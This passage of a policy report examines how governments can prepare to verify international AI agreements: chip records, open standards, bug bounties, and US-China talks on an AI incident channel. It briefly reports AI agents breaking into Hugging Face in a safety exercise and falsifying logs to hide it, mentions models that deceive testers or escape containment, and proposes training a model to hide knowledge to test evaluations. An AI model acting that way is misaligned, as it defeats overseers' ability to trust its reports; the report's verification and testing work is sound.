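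Armed forces will still want some AI computing on their own bases. Harack and colleagues suggest that an agreement could begin by exempting a few sites or jobs from some checks and tighten the limits later. That could work if most large clusters are elsewhere. If a state has put much of its computing on military bases, it will have to either move the machines or ask for exemptions so broad that the agreement means little.

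Without an agreement, separation has modest benefits. It keeps data centre contractors away from weapons and makes a fire or attack at one site less likely to damage the other. To see whether the policy is working, a government can ask its defence ministry which of the country's large AI sites it would let a foreign inspector enter. If the share of computing at sites closed to inspectors rises from year to year, the policy is failing.

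### Records of chips and the machines that make them

Nuclear inspection offers a model for national chip records. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses to check national nuclear programmes. One is an itemised list of all the nuclear material at a facility, including its type, quantity and location and any changes since the last report. Krawec suggests an equivalent list for data centres, covering chips, other processors, memory, storage, networking equipment and cooling systems.

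She rates the feasibility of this idea as low because it would need an international body with the power to demand the lists. A national government can start without such a body by passing a law that requires companies on its territory to hand over the lists.

Suppose a company reported 100,000 chips last year, bought 20,000 and sold or scrapped 5,000. It should now have 115,000. If inspectors find 112,000, the company has to explain what happened to the other 3,000. Nuclear inspectors make the same kind of comparison to detect missing material.

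A government also needs information that doesn't come from the companies. The nuclear agency runs a database that collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and other public material twice a day. Each analyst spends five minutes to an hour a day checking the entries. Krawec considers a similar database for AI highly feasible, since nobody needs a state's permission to collect public information. The database could include shipping records for computing hardware, which officials could compare with the companies' lists.

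Records of chip-making equipment help governments account for chips made in secret, which never appear in sales records. A government that knows where the advanced machines are can estimate how many chips they could produce. IFP says that even China's limited production of AI chips has relied on American and allied equipment, so the countries that sell and service these machines may already hold much of this information.

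A count of chips inside a country can miss much of the computing its companies use. IFP cites a White House claim that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used cloud services to train its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. A useful record would therefore cover who rents large amounts of computing as well as who owns the chips. IFP wants the Commerce Department to collect customer information from US chipmakers and keep a registry. A later section covers the more contested question of whether chips should also report their own location.

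The government can keep these records private and still make them useful for a future agreement. Harack and colleagues suggest using cryptographic commitments as a form of escrow. If a government committed to each year's chip records this way, it could later prove that it hadn't rewritten them before negotiations. The commitment would not prove that the records were true, so a rival would still want to choose entries at random and check them against the machines.

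Chip records help a government enforce export controls, catch smugglers and plan its electricity supply. Companies must spend time reporting, and the government must protect a list that would be valuable to foreign spies or saboteurs. Large unexplained gaps between sales and inventories show that chips are going missing or that companies are reporting badly. Records that balance perfectly every year may also be unreliable if nobody has visited a data centre to count the chips.

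### Public money in 2026

US programmes support parts of this work, usually for other reasons. In March, a NIST (2026) presentation listed five focus areas for CAISI, as it was then called: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure use, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Verifying international agreements was not among them, though tracking competition and protecting models would give staff some of the skills it requires. That month NIST (2026) also announced a research collaboration on measuring AI systems, which would inform voluntary standards for assessing effects such as workforce productivity.

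The plans aimed directly at verification are still proposals. IFP wants CAISSI to lead a consortium with industry that would fund researchers, run the shared test sites and build a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants DARPA to develop complete prototypes and the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science. IFP's precedent is Project Vela, through which DARPA's predecessor developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 nuclear test ban. Vela is good evidence that a government can fund verification research by itself. But its sensors were built to detect nuclear explosions from a distance, so they required far less cooperation from the Soviet Union than a device inside a data centre would require from the country being checked.

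The highest price in these plans is for a secure data centre to protect valuable models from theft. IFP cites RAND estimates of $37 million to $50 million for a small proof of concept and $277 million to $345 million for a full-scale version. Even the proof of concept would cost several times CAISSI's annual budget. A secure data centre would be useful even without an agreement, and a government could use it to practise guarding and monitoring the kind of building that two states might later share.

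Comparisons with other governments are harder. CAISSI's budget implies that its British counterpart receives about $80 million a year, but that figure covers the whole institute and doesn't show how much goes to verification. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Krawec describes as a set of voluntary measures that developers can use to show compliance with EU law. The code may get companies used to documenting their models, though its purpose is regulation inside the EU. The American examples are a partial list and aren't evidence that Britain, China or the EU is doing less. A planner comparing these governments would have to go through each one's budgets, siting rules and chip-reporting requirements.

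## Publishing standards and paying for flaws

National groundwork gives a government trained staff, prototypes, private tests and chip records, but a rival has no reason to trust any of them. Publishing some of this work lets the rival examine it, even before the two sides are talking. An *open standard* is a published specification that anyone may read, criticise and implement. A state acting alone can publish a standard and offer a bug bounty for flaws in it, but these steps help a future agreement only if foreigners take part.

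### What a rival can learn from a published design

The specification for the network tap would state which traffic the tap records, how it hashes that traffic, and what it may send out of the building. The rival's engineers can check this specification for mistakes. They can also build their own tap from it, feed the same traffic to both taps and compare the hashes. If the hashes differ, either one tap has a fault or the specification is ambiguous, and it is better to find that out before anyone signs a treaty.

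A good specification also states what the device does not do. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O*, the published design for recording a cluster's traffic, offers raw evidence of how a state used its computers. It does not address whether the declared work complies with an agreement or whether the state has undeclared computers. A rival state can read the design and see which further checks are needed.

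For hardware, the state can publish circuit diagrams, parts lists and the source code of the software inside. It should also publish exact instructions for turning that code into the finished program. The rival can then build the program itself and confirm that the result is identical to the one the state distributes.

The device's design has to stay secure against someone who knows everything about it except its secret keys, because a Prover will have the device in its own building for years and can examine it whether or not the design is published. Cryptographers have long worked by this rule. Publication also gives a cheat more to study, but hiding the design would mainly keep out people who might have reported a flaw.

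Publishing a design cannot prove that the device in the data centre matches it. A factory could change a part, or the operator could alter the device after installation. Asking the device to identify itself only partly helps. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) describes a form of attestation in which the device has a unique built-in key and its vendor issues the certificate that vouches for the key. A rival that distrusts the vendor has little reason to believe the certificate.

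The alternative is to open some devices and compare them with the drawings. A state that wants foreigners to trust its design should use the simplest chips that can do the job, because engineers can image simple, single-layer chips far more reliably than advanced ones. Both sides would still have to vet the finished equipment together. Publishing a specification also doesn't show that the design has no flaws, and it is very little evidence of security if no skilled person has studied the specification.

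### Checking a test with secret questions

A state has good reason to hide some of its test questions, but it can still publish the method, the scoring rules and a set of sample questions. It can also publish the results of a *meta-evaluation*, which tests whether an evaluation measures what it is meant to.

Suppose the hidden questions are meant to detect dangerous knowledge of chemistry. The testers could train two versions of the same model, one with the relevant material and one without it. If both get similar scores, the test isn't measuring that knowledge. They could then train a third version to hide what it knows and see whether the test catches it. These models would need careful guarding, so the testers would be sensible to try the procedure first on a harmless branch of chemistry.

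A rival may still suspect that the state has rigged the questions. Cryptographic commitments could help. Suppose the state commits to 200 hidden questions before the test. Afterwards, the rival picks 50 at random, and the state reveals them to a few cleared experts from the rival's side. The experts check the questions against the commitments and judge whether they are fair. If the state had rigged 20 of the 200, the experts would see about five of them on average.

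The check takes a lot of work because the state has to replace the 50 questions it revealed. It also covers only the questions, not the program that runs the test.

### Two American encryption standards

American encryption standards are the nearest tested precedent for a verification standard that one state develops, because other countries have used them since the 1970s. NIST and its predecessor issued them, often with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones.

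That help caused trouble from the start. According to Thomas Berson's history, the Data Encryption Standard of 1977 grew from a single candidate, offered by IBM. The NSA worked with IBM to change some of its internal tables and shorten its key, and nobody released the design criteria for the tables. Years later, cryptographers worked out that the new tables protected the standard against an attack that outside researchers hadn't discovered at the time. The shorter key had made it weaker. Without the reasons for the changes, outsiders couldn't tell which one strengthened the standard and which one weakened it.

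#### The open competition

NIST chose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), through a competition. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) is NIST's own account. NIST announced the project in January 1997, discussed the selection criteria at a public workshop in April, and called for entries in September. It wanted a public algorithm that anyone in the world could use without royalties.

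Entrants from twelve countries submitted the fifteen designs that NIST accepted. Cryptographers spent almost two years attacking them and met to compare results, including at a 1999 conference in Rome (*Second Advanced Encryption Standard Candidate Conference*, 1999). NIST cut the field to five, received 136 sets of comments on the finalists and put them all online. It considered scoring the designs by formula, but people disagreed about how to weight the criteria, and a formula that the public hadn't discussed could have looked unfair. NIST made an overall judgement instead and published its reasons at length.

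*NIST selects algorithm for a new Advanced Encryption Standard* (Jackson, 2000) reported that the winner was Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. NIST chose a foreign design over finalists from IBM and RSA Laboratories.

#### The suspected trapdoor

In 2006, NIST published Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC), an algorithm that generates the random-looking numbers from which computers make secret keys. Anyone who can predict its output can defeat most of the encryption that relies on it. The algorithm uses two fixed public values, P and Q. Cryptographers believe it is secure if P and Q are chosen at random, but someone who chooses them in a particular way can keep a secret that makes the output predictable. The NSA supplied both the algorithm and the values.

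The fullest public account is *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014), which includes separate reports by outside experts. NIST staff asked in 2004 where the values came from and were told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. By 2005, members of the drafting committee knew that a trapdoor was possible. In 2006, researchers showed that the output was also slightly biased. Discarding some of the output would have fixed the bias and closed the possible trapdoor, but NIST accepted the NSA's claim that no fix was necessary.

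NIST let users generate their own values by a verifiable method. But anyone who wanted official certification had to include the NSA's values, and NIST knew of nobody who had asked to have other values certified.

The standard stood until September 2013, when news outlets reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The documents described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. NIST told people to stop using Dual_EC and later removed it from its recommendations. In announcing the removal, NIST cited both its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm", as quoted in Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014).

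Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, wrote in his report to the committee that the NSA had very probably created a trapdoor. Richard George, a cryptographer who spent 41 years at the agency, denies it in Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency's cryptography back door, say scientists*. He insists the values were random, though he says he was told how the agency generated them. Felten thought that including the algorithm would have been a mistake even if George were right, because the appearance of a trapdoor is enough to discourage people from adopting a standard. NIST should have asked whether a trapdoor was possible instead of asking whether one existed.

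#### Why foreigners accepted one of them

| | AES | Dual_EC |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the design | Open call, with entries from twelve countries | The NSA |
| Access to early drafts | Free to everyone | Partly behind an industry committee's paywall |
| Handling of objections | NIST posted the comments and published its reasons | NIST responded informally and kept poor records |
| Independent expertise | Cryptographers worldwide attacked the entries | NIST had no specialist in the relevant mathematics and deferred to the NSA |
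| Result | Worldwide use | Withdrawal |

Both final specifications were public, and outsiders found the problem with Dual_EC early. The algorithm stayed in the standard for years because nothing obliged NIST to act on what they found. A state that publishes a verification design should therefore promise to answer every serious objection in writing and to remove any part whose safety depends on trusting its own agencies.

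AES was also a national project, run by an American agency for American government use, so national control alone didn't deter foreigners. They had a say in the criteria before the contest began, could enter it, and could see why the winner won. The US government's willingness to use a standard itself may have been less reassuring than it sounds, because a government risks less from a trapdoor if it believes that only its own spies can open it. The Defense Department was already using Dual_EC, and NIST gave that as a reason for not changing it.

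Felten suggested that NIST could have held a public ceremony to generate P and Q at random. A state developing a network tap could do the same for any fixed values in the design. It could also invite entries from the rival's universities and hold one of the meetings abroad.

A standards body shouldn't shut out its country's intelligence agencies, which may know about attacks that nobody else does, but it needs enough expertise of its own to reject their advice. *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review* (Kelsey, 2015) explains that NIST decided to identify NSA co-authors, require public review of NSA algorithms and answer comments in public. Kelsey, who worked on the Dual EC DRBG standard at NIST, doubted that new procedures would be enough without more independent cryptographers and a change of culture.

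An open competition also takes time and many willing experts. NIST needed nearly four years to choose AES. Bart Preneel, a cryptographer at the university where Rijmen worked, praised the contest in his report to the committee, but warned that NIST had since published too many documents for researchers to review properly. The shortage of reviewers is far worse in AI verification, which is a small field. A government would do better to put one or two designs through a full competition than to publish a dozen that nobody has time to attack.

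The success of AES is only weak evidence that a rival state would allow a verification tap in its data centre. AES users run the standard on their own machines to protect their own data, while a tap would collect evidence for another state.

### Open designs for AI verification

Most of the open work on AI verification is still at the draft stage. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, describes a system that engineers could fit to existing data centres and asks specialists to point out its flaws. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* asks readers to attack a similar design on paper before anyone attacks equipment in a laboratory. Reviewing a design on paper takes little effort and can catch errors of reasoning, but it won't reveal a seal that can be removed without leaving a trace or a sensor that drifts when it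 gets hot.

A few teams are building equipment. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running parts of the declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also covers Lucid Computing, a startup that wants its research to lead to open standards.

Other projects start from ordinary computer security. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) reviews existing security standards as a basis for future minimum requirements for data centres. *OPAQUE and TII Launch Open Standard for Verifiable AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) covers a standard from a confidential-computing company and a research institute in the United Arab Emirates. A rival state would want to know who besides the vendor had tried to break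 such a standard, even though it may be useful to the vendor's customers. That caution is reasonable because Intel (2026) acknowledges that both it and its competitor AMD have reported flaws in their confidential-computing firmware.

### Running a bug bounty

There seems to be no public bounty yet for AI verification equipment, but people have run similar contests on other hardware. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* offers $20,000 to the first person to defeat the AES encryption on one of the company's chips through side channels, which are physical traces such as power use. At IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* in May 2026, some teams used language models to hide malicious changes in small circuits and others tried to find them. This is similar to checking a chip against its design, though on a much smaller scale.

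The nearest equivalent in AI verification is a test by an appointed team. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an arrangement in which the company builds the equipment and a government-funded institute attacks it. The institute writes its test plan without showing it to Lucid first, and both sides agree on the rules for publication before testing starts, so that Lucid can't suppress a bad result.

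One of Lucid's targets is to estimate computing from power use to within 10 per cent. On the 40-megawatt job in the earlier example, an error of that size could hide about 4,000 chips. A device can therefore meet the target and still be too inaccurate for a particular treaty.

A government that wanted to open such testing to everyone would first have to define what counts as a break. For a network tap, the government could pay anyone who makes the tap record false traffic without raising an alarm, gets secret data out of it, or opens its case without leaving a trace. The rules should let contestants keep the tap for weeks and take it apart, because a Prover could do the same, but should forbid attacks on working data centres.

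Contestants need real devices, including spares to destroy, and somewhere realistic to test them. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers qualified researchers free space in a working data centre in California if they agree to publish their results. The site has one cabinet installed and doesn't guarantee any AI chips, so it suits work on power, cabling and physical access better than tests on a full training run.

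The judges should not work for the manufacturer or the sponsoring government, because either might want to dismiss an embarrassing finding. Including a few experts the rival respects would make the results more useful later. For the same reason, the government should check in advance that its sanctions and export rules allow foreigners to receive the devices and the prize money.

Payments should rise with the damage a flaw could do, and incomplete work should earn something too. Raspberry Pi asks contestants to report a leak even if they can't turn it into a full attack, since the company can fix it either way. Paying a second person who independently finds the same flaw is also worthwhile, because duplicate reports help to estimate how many flaws remain, and a bounty that pays only the first finder discourages them.

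Disclosure needs more care than in an ordinary bounty, because if reports go only to the sponsoring government, it gets a private list of ways to defeat equipment that its rival may later rely on. The judges could instead send each report to engineers on both sides at once, allow perhaps 90 days for a repair, and then publish it. The contest should also finish before the equipment goes into mass production.

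### Estimating how many flaws remain

Suppose two teams test the same tap without communicating. One finds 8 flaws and the other finds 6, including 3 that the first team also found. Together they have found 8 + 6 − 3 = 11 flaws.

*Capture-recapture*, a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations, gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both teams missed. The second team found 3 of the first team's 8 flaws, so it seems to find about three-eighths of the flaws that exist. If the 6 flaws it found are three-eighths of the total, the total is 8 × 6 / 3 = 16. Together the teams found 11 different flaws, so about 5 remain.

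With numbers this small, the estimate is very uncertain. If the teams had found 4 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 12, with 2 left to find. If they had found only 2 in common, it would be 24, with 12 left.

The calculation also assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. Teams with the same training and tools tend to notice the same things. If all 6 of the second team's flaws were also on the first team's list, the estimate would be 8 × 6 / 6 = 8, which would suggest that no flaws remained to be found. Even teams that never meet will both tend to find the easy flaws, which also makes the estimate too low. If the teams divide the work, say with one examining the hardware and the other the software, they will find few of the same flaws and the estimate will be too high.

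A sponsor can reduce these errors by hiring teams from different countries and technical backgrounds and having each team examine the whole device. It could pay them fixed fees and run the public bounty at the same time. Even then, the sponsor would learn little from the estimate about flaws that only a state could find, and one serious flaw may be enough to defeat the device.

An intelligence service may also find a flaw and keep it secret. Felten pointed out in his report on NIST that weaknesses in standards can help the NSA spy, especially if few others know about them. A flaw in a network tap could let a Verifier steal a rival's models or let a Prover hide a training run, and either would be worth far more to a state than a $20,000 prize.

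Withheld flaws make the equipment look safer than it is. Suppose the second team in the example withholds one of the flaws that only it found and reports 5. The estimated total drops to 8 × 5 / 3, or about 13, of which 10 are known. About 3 flaws then seem to remain unreported, but the full results imply that there are 6, including the one the team withheld.

If both states install the same tap, each has some reason to report flaws that the other might find and use. But an intelligence service that thinks only it has found a flaw may still risk keeping it secret. A state should therefore plan for at least one unreported flaw and add a separate check, such as power sensors, that would keep working if someone defeated the tap.

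## Choosing partners and opening technical talks

After a government has published a design and paid outsiders to attack it, it must choose which other governments to approach. Allies are easier to work with, but the state it most wants to check is usually its main rival, which for the United States is China. In 2026 the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have not announced any work on verification, so they still have to decide whether the talks should prepare for it.

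### Allies first, rivals first, or both

Allies can start practical work quickly because their engineers can tell each other about weaknesses in a device with less fear that the other side will exploit them. Allies and other third countries also control resources that an agreement between the United States and China would need. IFP points out that American and Chinese developers both use large amounts of computing in third countries, so a verification arrangement has to cover those countries as well.

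Allies risk designing equipment for people who trust each other. Two friendly governments could test a network tap for a year without involving an engineer who suspects it could be used to steal secrets. If they then settle the standard between themselves, the rival can only accept or refuse a finished product. In the Brookings Institution commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) regret that the international network of AI safety institutes, launched in November 2024, left China out.

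An agreement among allies also doesn't address the main fear, which is that a rival will keep developing AI while others pause. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* quotes an interview in which US Vice President JD Vance was unsure whether his country would pause AI development even if the risks became intolerable, partly because China might continue.

Opening talks with the rival first addresses that fear directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. They make verification a key part of the plan because the parties don't trust each other. Early talks would also reveal the rival's objections while a design is still easy to change. If Chinese engineers would never accept a tap that handles unencrypted traffic, American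 engineers should find out before they build one.

But talks with a rival can expose secrets, and a political quarrel can end them at any time. The state that is ahead may also see little reason to share. After meeting Xi Jinping in September, Donald Trump told reporters that the United States was leading by at least a year and said, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If the two powers write the rules alone, the countries that host their data centres may refuse to enforce them.

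IFP recommends talking to both allies and rivals. A government could divide the work by how much each task reveals. It could attack prototypes and rehearse inspections with its allies, since this exposes weaknesses in its equipment. It could discuss with its rival what each side would need to see before accepting a device. Its engineers could then change the prototypes to meet the rival's objections and test them again with allies.

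Holding talks with allies and a rival at the same time takes people away from research, a serious problem in a field with so few specialists. Allies may also worry about what the government tells the rival, and the rival about what it tells the allies. Holding both still looks like the better plan, as long as the talks with the rival start small and the government tells each side what it will pass on to the other. Finishing the talks with allies first would save some staff time but could produce a design that the rival won't accept.

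### Which subjects rivals can share

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) describes four kinds of risk from joint safety research. The research might make AI more dangerous everywhere, help the rival catch up, expose secrets about other strategic technology, or give someone an opportunity to do harm.

Ordinary safety research can carry all of these risks. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it safer, but also more capable. Tests of whether a model could help someone build a nuclear or biological weapon draw on sensitive knowledge about those weapons. If two states build infrastructure together, either could hide a backdoor (a secret way in) in it.

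Bucknall and colleagues compare four areas of research and conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly well suited to cooperation. Verification research is less likely to make anyone's models more capable, because its purpose is to prove what a computer did. The two sides can also limit the work to properties they both already understand. A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as one for testing a model before release, and a state can describe it without handing over the model.

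Verification research still needs precautions. The table applies the four categories to joint work on a network tap.

| Risk | How it could arise | A possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| More dangerous AI everywhere | Studying the traffic shows how to train models more efficiently | Study only how to record and check traffic |
| Help for the rival | Engineers explain how a leading company connects its chips | Use ordinary commercial servers |
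| Loss of other secrets | A test reveals how a government protects its networks | Use invented data at a site with no other purpose |
| An opportunity for harm | One side hides a backdoor in the shared software | Let each side build the program from published code and test it separately |

Bucknall and colleagues cite two Cold War ideas that show how careful design can reduce these risks. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The early versions were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. The Open Skies Treaty, which grew out of a 1950s proposal, lets states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory. The observed state can first inspect the aircraft to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors,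 or supply an aircraft of its own. A Prover could likewise ask to inspect a tap or supply its own.

Bucknall and colleagues compare the areas by risk but don't investigate the specific benefits of each. A subject could be safe to discuss and still contribute little to an agreement. Planners should also ask what they would do differently once they had the result. For instance, if they learned that the other side would reject any device made by a particular supplier, they could choose another supplier before paying for a prototype.

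### What the United States and China have agreed

Since 2019, Brookings and a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing have brought together experts on AI and national security for unofficial talks. In an earlier article, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, MacCarthy and Schonander say that these talks helped lay the groundwork for a meeting between the US and Chinese governments in Geneva in May 2024.

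The Geneva meeting went badly because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade. Six months later, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The next opening came when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. On 19 May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

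Officials held a first exchange in September, during trade negotiations in the United States. China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Using that mechanism gives the talks regular meetings, but it could repeat the problem in Geneva if the delegates are trade officials.

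Later that month, Xi visited Washington, and the two governments agreed to create a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a further dialogue by November. The White House did not say when the channel would start, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reported that it was still unclear which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", but China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

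In a speech covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the November talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

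Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main AI result was a statement about military use. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reported for The Epoch Times that Trump also announced some "joint guardrails", but the White House did not answer the newspaper's request for further comment. Neither account gives details of an exchange of testing methods, a start date for the incident channel or a plan for verification.

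Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries had objected. The presidents still met and discussed AI safety despite the dispute. This is only weak evidence that technical talks would survive a larger dispute, because the presidents also had trade to discuss.

IFP wants the United States to tighten its chip controls. It estimates that American models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones and that better policy could, in the best case, extend the lead to more than two years. It argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. But China has less reason to join talks it thinks will lock in its disadvantage. MacCarthy and Schonander therefore want to keep export controls off the agenda and warn against using safety talks to limit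 what Chinese models can do.

### Chinese views of cooperation

According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said in Shenzhen that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination on AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. His statement covers more than military decisions but is less specific than the result Bessent described.

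Some Chinese researchers and commentators have more detailed ideas. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security centre, Dong argues that developers should rigorously test models for dangerous abilities before release. Dong also says that well-designed systems can keep tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Parties other than the developer can also hold these records, and cryptography can prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing the model or its data. This resembles the cryptographic commitment scheme that Harack and colleagues propose.

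In *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026), published by the Chinese business news service Yicai Global, Zhang Yue argues that growing competition makes it more important to cooperate on safety, crisis communication, technical standards and scientific research. An article from Tsinghua's security centre, CISS, points to signs that China and the United States are converging on the importance of AI safety, and urges both governments to move quickly and with a clear purpose.

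Chinese technical guidance also covers some of the risks that worry American developers. In The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*, the analyst Poe Zhao explains that a framework from a national standards committee covers models that improve themselves, deceive their testers or escape containment. The framework also recommends that developers check a model's safety during training. But it is only guidance, and it gives independent evaluators no right to continuing access.

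These sources suggest the two sides could have a serious technical conversation, but they don't show that the Chinese government would let foreign inspectors or devices into its data centres. Proposals from scholars are still useful to an American planner as Chinese starting points for discussion. For example, an American delegation could go through the records Dong describes and ask which ones a Chinese developer could show to a foreign government.

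### Building the incident channel in the right order

To set up the incident channel, two governments need to name contacts and agree to call each other, but each can only report incidents it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the American international broadcaster VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one side alerts the other.

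Alerts meant to build trust between countries can damage it if their domestic reporting systems differ. Suppose two countries each have ten serious incidents in a year. One requires companies to report them, and its government learns of nine. The other relies on voluntary reports, and its government learns of three. If both governments pass on everything they know, the first will send nine alerts and receive only three, and it may conclude that the other is hiding something.

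Neither country has a complete reporting system. Lee and Hedlin say in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have passed reporting laws, but federal bills have stalled. The accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September doesn't require them to report to regulators. A federal task force is designing a reporting system, but the task force has no regulatory powers, so making the system compulsory would take further action.

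China's government has more authority over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin say that several agencies share the work and that China has no specialised central body like CAISI. IFP, by contrast, counts China among the countries that have set up something similar to a national AI institute. Either way, American officials need to know which Chinese office can answer a technical question and speak for the others. Zhao also says that many of China's binding AI rules apply when a company offers a service to the public, so companies might not have to report an accident with a model used only inside a laboratory.

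Choosing the threshold is also difficult. Triolo suggests that one likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models have already broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that broke into a website and only read some files would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

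A low reporting threshold could flood the channel with minor incidents, while a high one could leave it unused until a crisis, when nobody would have practised with it. The two sides could start by exchanging written accounts of past incidents and marking which ones they would have reported. Each side would learn how the other applies its definitions, and neither would have to reveal a new weakness.

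Triolo is right that reporting systems have to work before the channel can. But the governments should discuss definitions while they are still drafting their domestic rules. Each can then pass its own law without waiting for the other. If one country's law measures incidents by financial loss and the other's by the number of computers affected, the two may have to rewrite their rules before they can agree on a threshold.

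Triolo expects the channel to need dedicated technical staff on each side, and says how long it lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information. An alert about a software flaw, for example, could help the recipient defend itself or attack others. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes phasing in a coordinating group supported by smaller groups of technical officials, industry representatives and cybersecurity specialists. Specialists could then discuss an incident without waiting for the next summit.

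Setting up an incident channel would give officials practice in defining terms and protecting information, which they would also need to do for a verification regime. The channel is not itself a verification system, because the government receiving an alert may have no way to check it and wouldn't know about incidents the other side left out.

### Should the talks prepare for verification?

IFP wants the US government to use the new dialogue to develop compatible guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. As a precedent, IFP cites a set of safety commitments that both American and Chinese companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024. IFP also wants the dialogue to cover which verification technologies the two countries would use and in what settings, such as when they check each other or when a third party does the checking. Each country could use the answers to guide its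 own research.

MacCarthy and Schonander prefer a regular exchange between technical experts, covering a short list of risks such as cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable software. Each side would share how it tests for and reduces these risks. The two sides would not trade concessions or aim for a treaty or even shared norms. MacCarthy and Schonander borrow this idea from Sheehan (2026), who calls it "AI safety in parallel" in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*.

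The disagreement depends on whether one country's precautions are worth taking if the other does nothing. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can protect Americans whether or not Chinese companies do the same, so the United States doesn't need proof of Chinese testing before it starts. But as Vance's answer suggests, an American government may refuse to slow down AI research unless it can tell whether China is slowing down too. Parallel action could therefore work for many safety measures, but a limit on research would probably need verification.

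The politics favour a modest start. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, has said that the September summit's results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate. MacCarthy and Schonander accept that red lines and limits on releasing models might enter the dialogue later, once the two sides have built some trust. But verification equipment may take years to develop, so waiting until then to discuss verification could delay an agreement that both governments had come to want.

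IFP's request is small enough to fit into an exchange of practices. Experts could compare the devices and inspections that each side might accept, and neither side would have to promise to use them. If officials feared that even this would look like starting a negotiation, they could have the subject discussed first in the unofficial Brookings and Tsinghua talks. Joint equipment tests would come later and raise other problems.

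The paper that Shih and colleagues published on 24 November offers material for such a conversation. It examines how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. If the goal is that developers test powerful models before release, a checkable claim would be that a developer ran an agreed test on a particular model before a certain date and that the model scored below the danger level.

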